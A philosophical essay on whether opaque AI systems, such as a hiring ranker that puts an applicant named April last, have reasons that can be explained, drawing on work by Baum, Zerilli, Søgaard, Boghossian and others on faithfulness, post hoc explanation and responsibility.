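# Approximating the reasons behind opaque AI outputs: idealised models and charitable interpretation

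## Opaque systems and the reasons behind their outputs

Some companies use AI systems to screen and rank job applicants. Suppose one ranks an applicant named April last, and the company rejects her. April wants to know why. A manager who had made the decision could give reasons, such as her short work history. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) use this case in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* to ask whether anyone could do the same for the system. This is difficult because many such systems are neural networks, which contain a great many numbers but no readable list of reasons.

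Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, discusses another rejected applicant, Nora, who wants an explanation based in fact, not just a story that happens to make sense of the rejection. Most of the difficulty in answering her comes from this demand, since such a story would be easy to make up.

A system is opaque when people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) lists several causes of opacity: deliberate concealment, users' lack of technical training, and the size or complexity of the model. A court order could end concealment, and training might help users, but a large or complex system can stay opaque even to an expert who has the full code and every number in it. Philosophers in this debate are mainly interested in systems of this last kind.

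### How a network turns an input into an output

A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections. Each unit has a numerical activation, and each connection has a numerical weight. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) gives the influence of one unit on another as the first unit's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. Each unit uses a simple formula to combine the influences it receives, then passes the result on. The activations of the input units encode the case at hand, those of the output units encode the answer, and any units in between are called "hidden" units.

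A toy network with invented numbers illustrates the whole process. One input unit holds April's years of experience (4), and another holds the number of employers she has had (3).

- Hidden unit A gives experience a weight of 2 and employers a weight of −1, so its activation is 2 × 4 − 1 × 3 = 5.
- Hidden unit B gives experience a weight of −1 and employers a weight of 2, so its activation is −1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 2.
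- The output unit gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of −3, so April's score is 5 − 6 = −1.

Both hidden units also replace any negative result with zero, a common rule called ReLU. The system scores every applicant and sorts the list. If everyone else scores above −1, April comes last.

A training procedure, rather than a person, set the −3. It adjusts the weights over many examples, here perhaps the CVs of past employees together with ratings of their work, until the network's outputs come close to the recorded ratings. The training data doesn't specify what a hidden unit should stand for, though in the toy network one can still guess that B responds to frequent moves in a short career. Guessing gets harder with scale, and large language models have tens or hundreds of billions of parameters (the numbers set during training, mostly weights). These models use a design called the transformer,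 whose operations are still ordinary arithmetic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running set of numbers, with one part of the layer mainly moving information between positions in the text and another mainly transforming it.

### Sub-symbolic and distributed representation

An older kind of program might have contained the line "if the applicant has had three employers in four years, subtract six points". Such a program works by manipulating symbols that stand for things in the world. Where a symbolic program has one symbol, a network typically has the activations of many units, each representing a fragment of what the symbol would express, and it does arithmetic on those activations. Smolensky called networks "subsymbolic" to mark this contrast.

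A related idea is distributed representation, in which a pattern of activity across many units represents each thing, and each unit helps to represent many things. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts this with local representation, in which each unit represents one thing. For example, suppose that, across two units, the pattern (1, 1) represents a degree from Yale and (1, −1) represents work experience abroad. The first unit has the same activation in both cases, so it can't be used alone to tell which fact is present, but the full pattern can. If an applicant has both, the patterns add up to (2, 0), so the second unit has zero activation even though it helps to represent each fact.

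Real networks contain units like this. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron (another word for a unit) in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether these share some subtle visual feature, they generated images that strongly excite the neuron. The images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with nothing evident in common. Such a neuron is called "polysemantic". Text models have them too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names. Something similar seems to hold in brains. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", a human brain cell famous for responding to pictures of the actress that also responded to her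 co-star Lisa Kudrow.

Olah and colleagues also found neurons that respond quite reliably to a curve at one particular angle. But neurons with several meanings make a network much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them combines 25 connections that nobody can examine individually.

Researchers have not settled why polysemantic neurons form. A popular answer, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to overlap. Barez and colleagues stress that for large language models this remains a hypothesis. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that polysemantic neurons can also arise when a network has enough dimensions for its features, as in the Yale example, where two units represent two facts.

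For April's question it matters little which account is right, because on either one there may be no unit that stands for "changes jobs too often" and no single weight that stores the rule against it. Hinton and colleagues made this point about memory, arguing that each connection helps to store many patterns, so one cannot point to where a particular item is kept.

### Three grades of access

Opacity comes in degrees. The philosopher John Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, distinguishes three grades of access to a system.

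A system is *tractable* if every calculation in it is open to inspection. All computer models have this property, however large they are. A system is *intelligible* if a person can also follow its parts and see what each contributes, though perhaps not all at once. It is *fathomable* if a person can take in the whole model, and could work through every step from input to prediction in a reasonable time. Zerilli sorts systems like this:

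| System | Tractable | Intelligible | Fathomable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear regression | yes | yes | yes |
| Long rule lists, boosted decision trees, random forests | yes | yes | no |
| Convolutional neural networks, support vector machines, humans | yes | no | no |

The toy network above is fathomable by any ordinary standard, but a large network is only tractable. A person doing one multiplication a second would need about 3,000 years to use each of 100 billion weights once. They would then have the output, which was already known, but would still be unable to tell April what had counted against her. Zerilli describes this as the gap between a formal explanation, which gives the computation, and a semantic explanation, which gives the function of the parts in producing the output.

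Zerilli attributes the loss of intelligibility to non-linearity. In a linear model, each input adds a fixed amount per unit to the result, whatever the other inputs are, so one can study the inputs separately. In a deep network, the effect of one input depends on the others. Søgaard, in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, disagrees and attributes the loss to size. One of his examples is a short chain of non-linear steps applied to a number x. The first step replaces x with 3x + 4 if x is above 30. The second multiplies the result by 4 and adds 3 if that result is above 15. It is easy to work out that the chain returns x for values up to 15, 4x + 3 for values between 15 and 30, and 12x + 19 above that, so a model can be non-linear and still easy to understand. Even a simple kind of model, such as a decision tree (a nest of if-then questions), becomes impossible to follow once it has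 a million branches.

Søgaard's position seems stronger, because Zerilli's own table counts random forests as intelligible even though they are not linear. Søgaard admits, however, that he has no proof that size is the only source of this kind of opacity. The dispute affects which remedies would work. If size is the problem, making a network more linear will not make it transparent. Nor will modest pruning, since even removing 95% of a million parameters leaves 50,000. Both philosophers agree that large networks are opaque.

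### Two kinds of reason

April's question is ambiguous because "reason" can mean two things. A *normative reason* is a fact that counts for or against an action or belief. For example, the fact that vegetables are healthy is a normative reason to eat them. A *motivating reason* is a consideration that an agent relied on, whether or not it is true. Baum and colleagues illustrate the difference with someone who eats spinach because they believe it is a good source of iron. It isn't, so the supposed iron is not a normative reason to eat spinach. But it is this person's motivating reason, and we have to mention it to explain their behaviour.

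The toy network can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose April really has 9 years of experience, but a scanning error turned the 9 into a 4. With the correct figure, unit A would have an activation of 15, unit B would drop to zero, and April's score would be 15 instead of −1. If we can speak of the system's motivating reasons at all (what that would take is a separate question), its reason for ranking April last was something like "three employers in only four years". That consideration is false, so it is not a normative reason against her.

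A *reason explanation* explains a decision by citing the decider's motivating reasons. Baum and colleagues require the cited information to have actually contributed to the output, and they rule out confabulation. The explanation need not be complete. People usually mention only one or two of many considerations when they explain what they did, and a system's reason explanation could be just as selective.

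This is narrower than a causal explanation, which may cite anything that made a difference to the outcome. The scanning error, the weight of −3 and the old CVs that shaped that weight during training are all causes of April's low rank. None of them is a reason for the ranking, since none is a consideration that counted against April in the decision. Zerilli gives a human example, in which a town council bans tall buildings. Detailed brain scans of every councillor during the debate might record many of the ban's causes. But a resident who wanted to know why the council imposed it would learn far more from hearing that the council wished to protect the area's recreational facilities and believed the ban was necessary for that.

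Most existing methods for explaining AI outputs are not designed to identify reasons. Kasirzadeh sorts many of them by the kind of pattern they identify. Some show which features of a CV correlate with the prediction, and others show which features caused it or would have changed it. Still others compare cases, for example by showing that Aron, whose CV closely resembles Nora's but who stayed longer in previous jobs, got the position. Such findings can be good evidence about a system's reasons, but someone still has to work out from them what counted for and against the applicant.

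### Post hoc explanation and faithfulness

Many of these methods do not examine the network's internals. They produce *post hoc explanations*, which a separate method generates after the system has given its output. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes the irony of responding to one complex system by adding a second. Zerilli calls these explanations "models of a model".

Since the explanation and the output come from different places, the explanation may misdescribe how the system reached the output. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the system actually did. Some popular methods do badly by this standard. Barez and colleagues report that different methods for scoring the importance of inputs can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the model's parameters. If a method would give the same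 explanation for a different network, that explanation can hardly describe how this network works.

Faithfulness also tends to cost simplicity. Søgaard compares the explainer's task to summarising *The Lord of the Rings*: a half-page summary has to drop more than a full page does. He states the task as a minimisation problem. One looks for the approximation with the lowest value of

total disagreement with the original's outputs + λ × number of parameters,

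where λ is a number that sets how much brevity matters. A large λ favours a short and rough explanation.

However, the first term of this formula measures agreement in outputs, which is weaker than faithfulness as defined above. In an example from Zerilli, a model uses prisoners' age and criminal history to predict whether they will reoffend, and has no information about race. In most data sets, age and criminal history both correlate with race, so an explanation that cited race might predict the model's scores quite well even though it would be wrong about what the model used. Zerilli thinks such an explanation would be somewhat misleading but still valuable, because it would pick up on a real correlation. Someone who wanted the system's motivating reasons would have to reject it.

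The same worry applies when a language model explains its own answer, even though no separate method produces the explanation. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) warns that these explanations often come after the decision and may not reflect the process behind it.

Philosophers have proposed two ways to give reasons for an AI system's outputs when its processing is inaccessible. One is idealisation, which involves building a simpler, partly false model of the system and inferring the reasons from it. The other is charitable interpretation, which involves treating the system as a rational agent and attributing to it the beliefs and aims that would make sense of its behaviour.

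## Why people want the system's reasons

How accurate an explanation has to be depends on what someone wants it for. April might want to improve her next application, or to find out whether the company discriminated against her. The manager handling her application might want an explanation before he decides. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) argues that the information needed to satisfy the moral motives for wanting explanations of automated decisions is difficult, if not impossible, to extract from the systems. A rough approximation might satisfy some of these motives but not others.

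### Herbert's disagreement with the system

Baum and colleagues focus on the manager, Herbert, who makes the final decision and uses the system's recommendation as one source of advice. In the version of the case that matters most for their argument, Herbert reads the applications himself and puts April among the best three. She has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and work experience abroad. The system ranks her in the top ten but recommends three other people, without explanation.

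Herbert's reasons are good but not conclusive, so he should take the recommendation seriously. A trustworthy watchdog has accredited the system as reliable, but Herbert knows that such systems can have hidden bugs or biases. He can't tell whether this one is biased against Black women, such as April, or has detected a pattern he missed, for example that people with her combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs.

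Baum and colleagues use the case to argue that people need the system's reasons in order to be responsible for what they decide. The argument has four premises:

1. When an AI-supported decision seriously wrongs someone, there should be a person whom others can rightly blame for it.
2. Often the only suitable person is a "human in the loop", who receives the system's recommendation and makes the final decision.
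3. People are directly responsible for a decision only if they are in a position to know what they are doing, under the descriptions that matter.
4. Without the system's reasons, Herbert can settle the disagreement only arbitrarily, and he can't know whether he is wronging April or harming his company.

It follows that Herbert is not directly responsible for either of these things, whichever he does.

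The case for wanting someone to blame rests on incentives and justice. A manager who expects to be blamed for bad decisions is likely to take more care. And if April has suffered discrimination, she should be able to demand an apology or amends from someone, unlike the victim of a natural disaster, who has no one to blame.

Baum and colleagues argue that it is hard to hold the developers or whoever bought the system responsible instead, because so many people contribute to such a system and often none of them could have foreseen the particular output. The developers may have built the least biased system possible, in which case they did nothing wrong. Baum and colleagues allow full automation in some cases, such as when the stakes are very low or there is no time to hand over to a human.

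The third premise is a standard condition in the philosophy of responsibility, known as the epistemic condition. Someone who turns on a light and, through a freak fault, electrocutes a neighbour is not directly responsible for the electrocution, because she could not have known she was causing it. Similarly, if Herbert simply followed a biased recommendation, he could know that he was rejecting April but not that he was discriminating against her. An explanation could help even if the system had no information about race. If the explanation gave April's postcode as a reason, Herbert might realise that she lives in a mostly Black neighbourhood, and check how the system ranks similar candidates from other areas.

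The fourth premise is easier to dispute. Herbert knows that he is guessing, and we often blame people for risks they knowingly take. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend doesn't know whether a car is coming, but is still to blame for a crash. But the driver could have waited, whereas Herbert has no safe option, since shortlisting April may be as bad a mistake as excluding her. Even if he wanted to damage the company, he would not know which choice would do it. So the argument seems to show that he is not to blame for the particular wrong he commits, though he might still be to blame for agreeing to work with a system he can't question.

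Human oversight also achieves little if the overseer has no real choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. A simulated AI blocked some actions as unsafe, leaving each person with six, four, two or one of the six possible actions. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People with one action felt less responsible than the others, but having two rather than six made no significant difference. The study supports a link between choice and feelings of responsibility, but it did not vary explanations, so it doesn't test whether they help.

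The argument also applies less well to AI agents, which carry out long tasks without asking permission at each step. An agent that handles dozens of emails an hour would be useless if someone had to approve each reply. Kevin Baum has since addressed such agents with other colleagues in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that a person set the agent's rules and values in advance, then inspect its logs and justifications. This person has to answer for what the agent does, even when they are not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. Being answerable in this way is different from being blameworthy, which is the issue in Herbert's case, so the two views are compatible.

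### The dilemma and the track record

Baum and colleagues use a dilemma to answer the objection that cases like April's hardly matter because Herbert and the system will usually agree. If Herbert agrees with the system, or has conclusive reasons of his own, the recommendation is pointless because he would have made the same decision anyway. If he disagrees and his reasons are not conclusive, the recommendation could improve his decision, but without an explanation it undermines his responsibility.

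The first half of this is too strong. Agreement from an independent source can reasonably make Herbert more confident, and a system that sorts thousands of applications saves time even if he would have sorted them the same way. But the second half doesn't depend on the first. If a company uses the system to correct its managers' mistakes, the system has to work when it disagrees with them.

Another objection is that Herbert could rely on track records. If he and the system had disagreed about 20 past candidates and the system was right about 14 of them, following it this time would not be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues concede that this sometimes works, but point out that the two records may be equally good, and that in hiring it can be hard to establish a record at all. Companies rarely find out how well a rejected applicant would have done.

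Even from a clear track record, Herbert could learn only that the system is probably right about April. He could not tell whether hers is one of the cases it gets wrong, or whether bias caused the error. If it did, he will discriminate against her without being able to know it.

### Disagreements of fact and of relation

The kind of explanation that would help Herbert depends on what he and the system disagree about. In a *disagreement of fact*, they differ over what is true, or how likely it is. The scanning error in the toy network would produce one, since Herbert would read the correct figure on April's CV. The explanation "only four years of experience" would let him find the mistake immediately, even if it left out how much those years counted. A short list of the most influential inputs and their values might be enough, provided the system really used them.

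In a *disagreement of relation*, Herbert and the system have the same facts but disagree about what those facts count for. For Baum and colleagues, a system treats information as a reason if the information plays a certain role in producing its output. Herbert and the system might give a fact different weights, take it to support opposite decisions, or disagree about whether it changes the force of another fact. A disabler stops another fact from counting as a reason, while an attenuator only weakens it. For example, a bribe that got April into Yale might disable her degree as a reason. The disagreement over the pattern of people leaving for better jobs is also one of relation, because Herbert and the system both have April's grades, languages and experience abroad, but the system counts the combination against her.

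Herbert can't settle a disagreement like this by checking the CV again. He needs to know which facts counted for April and which against, how strongly, and which of them affected how others counted. Some accurate explanations don't give him this information. Suppose he learns only that the system would have shortlisted April if she had not worked abroad. Her time abroad might have counted against her, or it might have stopped something else from counting in her favour. Herbert might think one of these reasonable and the other absurd, but he can't tell from the explanation which it was.

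### Justifying the decision instead

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, think looking for the system's reasons is a mistake. In their view, an effective explanation has to supply motivating reasons, and post hoc methods are supposed to supply these but can't. One such method, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the system's behaviour around one person's case and offers the coefficients as an explanation. Babic and colleagues call this a rationalisation. They note that if Steve and Stacey both apply for loans, Steve's coefficients will not fit Stacey, because a straight line that touches a curve at one point can't follow it everywhere.

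However, coefficients can vary between people without being wrong. In the toy network, one more year of experience adds 5 points to April's score if the system starts from 4 years, but only 2 if it starts from 9, so an accurate explanation would have to give different numbers in the two cases. The more serious worry is that the linear model may not be faithful to the system, even near Steve's case.

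Babic and colleagues suggest seeking a justification instead, meaning normative reasons for the decision. They compare this to an appeal, in which the judge considers whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what motivated the trial judge, who may not know either. They also argue that understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. People trust paracetamol although scientists don't fully understand how it works, and nobody would trust a perfectly transparent system for allocating organs if it penalised people who drive red sports cars.

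Babic and colleagues' main example is a queue of 100 patients who need kidneys. Fifty are Black, aged 21 to 30 and in good health, and fifty are white, aged 51 to 60 and in poor health. An algorithm gives the first fifty places to the white patients, and Tom, who is Black, comes 57th. To assess this, people would weigh things like need, the chance of a successful transplant and expected years of life, along with the principle that race should not count. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how Tom's place could be justified, though they consider whether a fair lottery might justify it. They would leave this reasoning to humans. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, also favour justifiability and argue that it is better than transparency for challenging decisions and avoiding bad outcomes.

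This works well for Tom, because the pattern of outcomes is enough to raise a serious complaint, but it helps Herbert much less. He already has a justification for shortlisting April, and he worries that the system has detected something that defeats it. He may not find out what that is by thinking harder about the facts as he sees them. The comparison with appeals is also imperfect, since an appeal judge has a written opinion to review, while Herbert has only a ranking.

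Motives sometimes matter in court as well. Babic and colleagues accept that evidence of a bribe would be relevant on appeal. Discrimination seems similar. If the real cause of April's low rank was her race, she would have a complaint even if the company could find good grounds for rejecting her.

### Rights, accuracy and the need for explanations

Some philosophers think that people like April have a right to an explanation. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh bases this right on informed self-advocacy. She argues that people need explanations to represent their own interests, plan around the rules that affect them and get mistakes corrected.

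In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases there is no such right. They consider three main versions of it. The first covers specific bureaucratic decisions, the second covers whole systems of automated decision-making, and the third appeals to public reason, the idea that those in power must justify what they do in terms all citizens could accept. They argue that these rights would be unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from them. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar matters in science policy.

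They concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. Herbert's disagreement could be one of these cases. His need for an explanation doesn't depend on April having a right to one, so Baum and colleagues can accept most of this argument. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, also focus on the decision-maker, arguing that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about and that relying on an opaque system can violate these duties.

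Some philosophers object to requiring explanations because they think accuracy is what matters. In medicine, for example, requiring them could mean using a less accurate system and missing more diseases. Buijsman (2026) replies in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that even if only outcomes matter, the system's accuracy is not the same as the accuracy of the final decision, because a human usually makes that decision.

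Buijsman cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. People without AI help were right 55.5% of the time. Those who saw the answers of an AI that was 86% accurate were right only 53.9% of the time, largely because they stuck to their own answer in 72% of disagreements with it. People can also rely on AI too much. In a study by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with AI help, and those with an 85% accurate system put in less effort and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one.

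It is less clear that explanations solve this problem. Buijsman reports that common types, such as scores for the importance of each input, have produced little or no improvement. He concludes that these explanations had not really explained the system, since people who saw them were no better at predicting its outputs. That is plausible, but it leaves only a few studies as evidence that better explanations would help. In some of these, researchers designed explanations that made the AI's answers easier to check, and people relied on wrong answers less often.

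An explanation doesn't have to be faithful to help in this way. If Herbert reads that people like April soon leave, he can check the company's records to see whether that's true. If it is, he has a reason to hesitate, even if the system never used that pattern. But if he wants to know whether the system discriminated against April, an explanation that misdescribes what it used could mislead him.

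Buijsman thinks organisations can use opaque systems before better explanations arrive, but should avoid those whose output is more or less the final decision. One tool for diagnosing sepsis suggests hypotheses and further tests, so doctors can use the test results to explain the eventual diagnosis. A health insurer automatically pays claims that score high enough and passes the rest to employees who assess them without AI help, so anyone whose claim is rejected can ask a person why.

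Herbert's company could copy the sepsis tool by having its system suggest questions for April's interview. The insurer's method would transfer less well. Paying one claim need not reduce what other claimants receive, but a shortlist has limited places, and each applicant the system selects automatically fills one. April could lose her place this way without anyone having decided against her.

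## What it takes for a machine to have a reason

Philosophers usually add that the agent sees a motivating reason as counting in favour of the action, as the person who eats spinach sees its supposed iron. It is much less clear that a neural network sees anything as counting for or against April.

Baum and colleagues deal with this by loosening the definition. On their functional account, a motivating reason is information that plays a certain role in determining a system's output, and the system need not be aware of it. Likewise, a system reasons, in what they call a "deflationary" sense, if it is disposed to reach certain conclusions given certain premises.

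### Finding reasons by their roles

Baum and colleagues don't define the role precisely, but it has to cover what Herbert needs to settle a disagreement of relation, such as a fact's direction and weight. One can find this information for the toy network by running the network on made-up applicants.

| Employers | Score with 4 years of experience | Score with 9 years of experience |
|---|---|---|
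| 1 | 7 | 17 |
| 2 | 6 | 16 |
| 3 | −1 | 15 |
| 4 | −8 | 14 |

Each extra employer lowers the score, so it works as a reason against the applicant. A third employer lowers the score by 7 points for someone with four years of experience, but by only 1 point for someone with nine years. April's short experience counts against her directly, since more experience would have raised her score, and it also makes her job changes count more heavily against her.

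These roles depend on what one compares April with. Having three employers counts against her if the comparison is with two, but in her favour if it is with four. Whoever writes the explanation has to pick a comparison, as people do, usually without noticing, when they explain their own decisions.

Filling in the table didn't require looking at the hidden units, and nothing in the table suggests that the network is aware of April. A real system has too many inputs for a complete table, but the same kind of test works on a few inputs at a time.

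### The thermostat and the frog

The functional account looks too generous when applied to a thermostat. When a thermostat set to 20 degrees registers 18, it turns on the heating. Information about the temperature determines this output, and the thermostat is disposed to respond the same way whenever the reading is below 20, so on this account it seems to have a motivating reason. That reason could even be false, for example if cold air from an open fridge lowered the reading in a warm room.

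Baum and colleagues could accept this. "It came on because the room was at 18 degrees" is a good explanation, and calling the temperature a reason does little harm, though it adds little to the ordinary mechanical explanation, which already contains the same information. The hiring system is different because it combines several considerations, some of which affect how others count. Herbert can dispute what the facts count for as well as what they are, whereas with a thermostat he could dispute little except the temperature.

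This makes having reasons a matter of degree. A sharper boundary could be drawn from the philosopher Hilary Kornblith's comparison of two animals, which Boghossian (2018) discusses in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*. A frog will suck up a metal pellet rolled in front of it as if the pellet were a fly, and it will keep doing this with further pellets. A nesting piping plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away, but it stops doing this for a particular animal once it has learned from experience that the animal is harmless. Kornblith thinks the plover reasons, because it combines what it perceives with stored information about the past.

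By this standard, the thermostat is in the same category as the frog. The hiring system is harder to classify. Its weights carry information from the CVs of past employees, and it combines this with the information on April's CV. But once its training has finished, it will make the same mistake again if the scanner misreads another 9 as a 4. A language model can at least use a correction for the rest of a conversation.

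### Taking one thing to support another

Paul Boghossian thinks that even the plover doesn't reason in the sense that matters most to the theory of knowledge. His main example, in *What is inference?* (2012), is someone who wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. She knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so she concludes that they are wet and chooses her shoes accordingly. The inference takes almost no effort, but Boghossian regards it as something she does, consciously and voluntarily.

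His account of inference includes the Taking Condition, which requires a thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw the conclusion because of that. The condition therefore requires both an attitude to the premises and a causal link from that attitude to the conclusion.

His example of a gloomy man in the style of Woody Allen shows why he wants more than a disposition. Whenever this man thinks "I am having so much fun", he then thinks "But there is so much suffering in the world". The transition is regular and depends on what the thoughts are about. But the first thought merely sets off the second, and the man isn't inferring that there is suffering from the fact that he is having fun.

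The example is awkward for Baum and colleagues, who cite Boghossian's discussion of inference when they introduce their deflationary sense of reasoning. The gloomy man seems to reason in that sense, since he is disposed to move from the thought that he is having fun to the thought that there is suffering. Yet it would be wrong to give his fun as his reason for believing in suffering. It may be equally wrong to give April's three employers as the system's reason for ranking her last.

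However, the two cases differ in how the link arose. Training strengthened the network's link between frequent moves and low scores because it helped the outputs match the recorded ratings, so frequent moves were a sign of low ratings in the training data. The gloomy man's habit has no such history. The network still doesn't take frequent moves to support a low score, since it has no view about whether moves are a good sign of anything. But Herbert can assess the link by asking whether people who move often do worse work, or whether past managers just disliked them.

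### Control and responsibility

Boghossian excludes machines for a different reason. In his view, the kind of inference that matters in the theory of knowledge has three features. The thinker bases her belief in the conclusion on the premises, we can assess that basis as good or bad, and we can hold her responsible for how well she reasoned. The third feature doesn't follow from the second, since digestion can also go well or badly, but we don't blame people directly for it because they don't control it.

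Boghossian concludes that "machine inferences" are not inferences in this sense, because we don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning. At most we might blame the people who designed, built or used them. He also excludes the plover, for lack of control, and the unconscious processing by which our visual system produces a three-dimensional image. He accepts that an account like Kornblith's may well fit whatever we are tempted to call inference in animals and machines.

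Much of the disagreement is therefore about which notion to use. Eva Schmidt, one of the philosophers behind the functional account, shares Boghossian's doubts about control. In the interview *Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt* (Schmidt and Steffen, 2025), she says she thinks current AI systems plausibly lack two-way powers, an idea she takes from Helen Steward. A two-way power is one that its holder can either exercise or not at a given moment. For example, someone in front of an open fridge can reach for the apple juice or leave it, whereas a fragile glass has only a one-way power, since it breaks whenever something strikes it hard enough.

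It would also be strange for Baum and colleagues to make responsibility a condition of having reasons. They want a human in the loop because the system can't be held responsible. If only things that could be held responsible had reasons, any system with reasons could be held responsible, and there would be much less need for Herbert.

Some philosophers reject the Taking Condition even for humans. One worry is that it leads to a regress. If the woman who remembers the rain needs a further inference to get from "my premises support this" to "the streets are wet", then that inference needs its own taking, and so on without end. Boghossian once thought this kind of problem couldn't be solved, but he now thinks a general state can guide what we do without any further inference. A tennis player who intends to use a backhand for balls to the left doesn't have to deduce each stroke from that intention.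 Boghossian adds that the taking may be tacit in quick, everyday inferences.

This reply makes it harder to exclude machines by the Taking Condition alone. If a tacit state is enough, someone could suggest that the hiring system's weights contain one. Boghossian avoids having to accept this mainly by requiring control.

Other philosophers would drop the taking condition, including Wright (2012) and Smithies, who argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that it can't plausibly explain all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take a middle position in *Inferential Transitions* (2017). For them, the core of inference is a transition between "discursive" (roughly, sentence-like) mental representations, guided by rules built into the architecture of the mind. They hold that such transitions are sufficient for implicit taking.

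On this middle position, the old symbolic program that subtracts six points for three employers in four years might be a better candidate for having reasons than a modern network. It has an explicit rule and something like sentences to apply it to, though one would still have to show that its symbols are mental representations. A network with distributed representations may have neither. So even a fairly relaxed theory of human inference could exclude the systems whose reasons people most want to know.

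### A language model that writes out its reasoning

A language model is a harder case for both accounts, because it can produce the sentences a reasoner would. If Herbert asked one to assess April's CV, it might write that three employers in four years suggest she will leave soon, and that this supports ranking her below the others. This looks like an explicit taking. But Boghossian requires the thinker to draw the conclusion because of the taking, and Baum and colleagues require a reason to have contributed to the output. On either account, it matters whether the written steps helped produce the answer.

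Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes several experiments on models that write out steps before answering. In one, researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that between 30% and 60% of the steps had very little effect on the answers to maths questions. In another, Subbarao Kambhampati's group replaced a model's correct steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse.

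The researchers the magazine interviewed agreed that negative findings, especially those about smaller open models, may not apply to the latest models. An OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the model reasons as a human would.

A step that made no difference to the answer fails on both accounts. But the answer may still have had reasons in the functional sense. If changing "three employers" to "one employer" in the prompt reliably moves April up, the number of employers played the right role, whatever the model wrote about it. Boghossian also requires control, so for him even a step that did affect the answer would not be enough.

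Mark Richard, whom Boghossian discusses, has a less demanding idea of responsibility. When the light won't go on, you may find yourself believing you probably pulled a wire loose while changing the bulb. You didn't perform the process that produced this belief, but you can check it and then keep it or give it up, and Richard thinks this makes you responsible for it. A model that reviews its own draft does something similar. In April's case, though, Herbert does the checking, and he can't do it well without knowing the system's reasons.

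### Three obstacles and two routes

The employer table was easy to make because the toy network has two inputs, both with ordinary names. Baum and colleagues describe three obstacles to finding a realistic system's reasons.

1. There may be no decision process of the relevant kind. The system may have learnt to do its task without any reasoning, as a person can know how to ride a bicycle without being able to state how. Its outputs would still be systematic, since otherwise it would be no better than a random generator.
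2. There may be a reasoning process that we can't get at, for example because the network represents the reasons in a distributed way across many artificial neurons.
3. We may gain access to the process and find that we can't understand it. It may involve too many dimensions, or use concepts that have no equivalent in ours. (Baum and colleagues note that the philosopher Donald Davidson doubted whether the idea of untranslatable concepts even makes sense.)

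Baum and colleagues think that if a system's reasoning process is hidden or too complicated, we can approximate it. The explanation will leave some things out and simplify others, but it may still be good enough, as explanations of human decisions often are. When Herbert says he favoured April for her language skills, he leaves out nearly everything that happened in his brain. They expect philosophers of science who study idealised models to help with this. If the system has no reasoning process, they think we can instead generate explanations from outside, by methodically interpreting its behaviour.

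In the deflationary sense, any system with systematic outputs already reasons, because it has dispositions. The second route would then seem never to be necessary. The first obstacle makes sense only if "decision process" means something richer, such as internal steps that represent and weigh considerations.

If the company replaced the toy network with a printed table of scores for every possible applicant, and had a clerk look up April's, the scores would be the same. They would also depend on experience and employers in the same way, but no part of the process would weigh one against the other. An explanation that described such a weighing would be roughly true of the network but false of the lookup, while one that described only how the scores depend on the facts would be true of both.

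Nobody could tell from the outside which of the two had produced April's score. The first two obstacles can't be told apart either, because the pattern of inputs and outputs can be the same whether a process is hidden or absent. So someone who sees only this pattern doesn't know whether there is any reasoning to approximate. They can still explain how the outputs depend on the inputs, but they shouldn't present that explanation as an account of the system's internal steps.

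### Graff's objection

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025), a reply to Zerilli and to Baum and colleagues, Joris Graff argues that neither approach provides reasons. He divides theories of reason explanation into two main families and argues that neither fits the methods for explaining opaque systems.

On the first family of views, which are causal or dispositional, an agent's motivating reasons depend on the states that cause its actions or dispose it to act. But motivating reasons also involve a normative attitude of treating something as counting for or against the action. Graff argues that it is unclear how the causal or dispositional states of a black-box model could ground this attitude.

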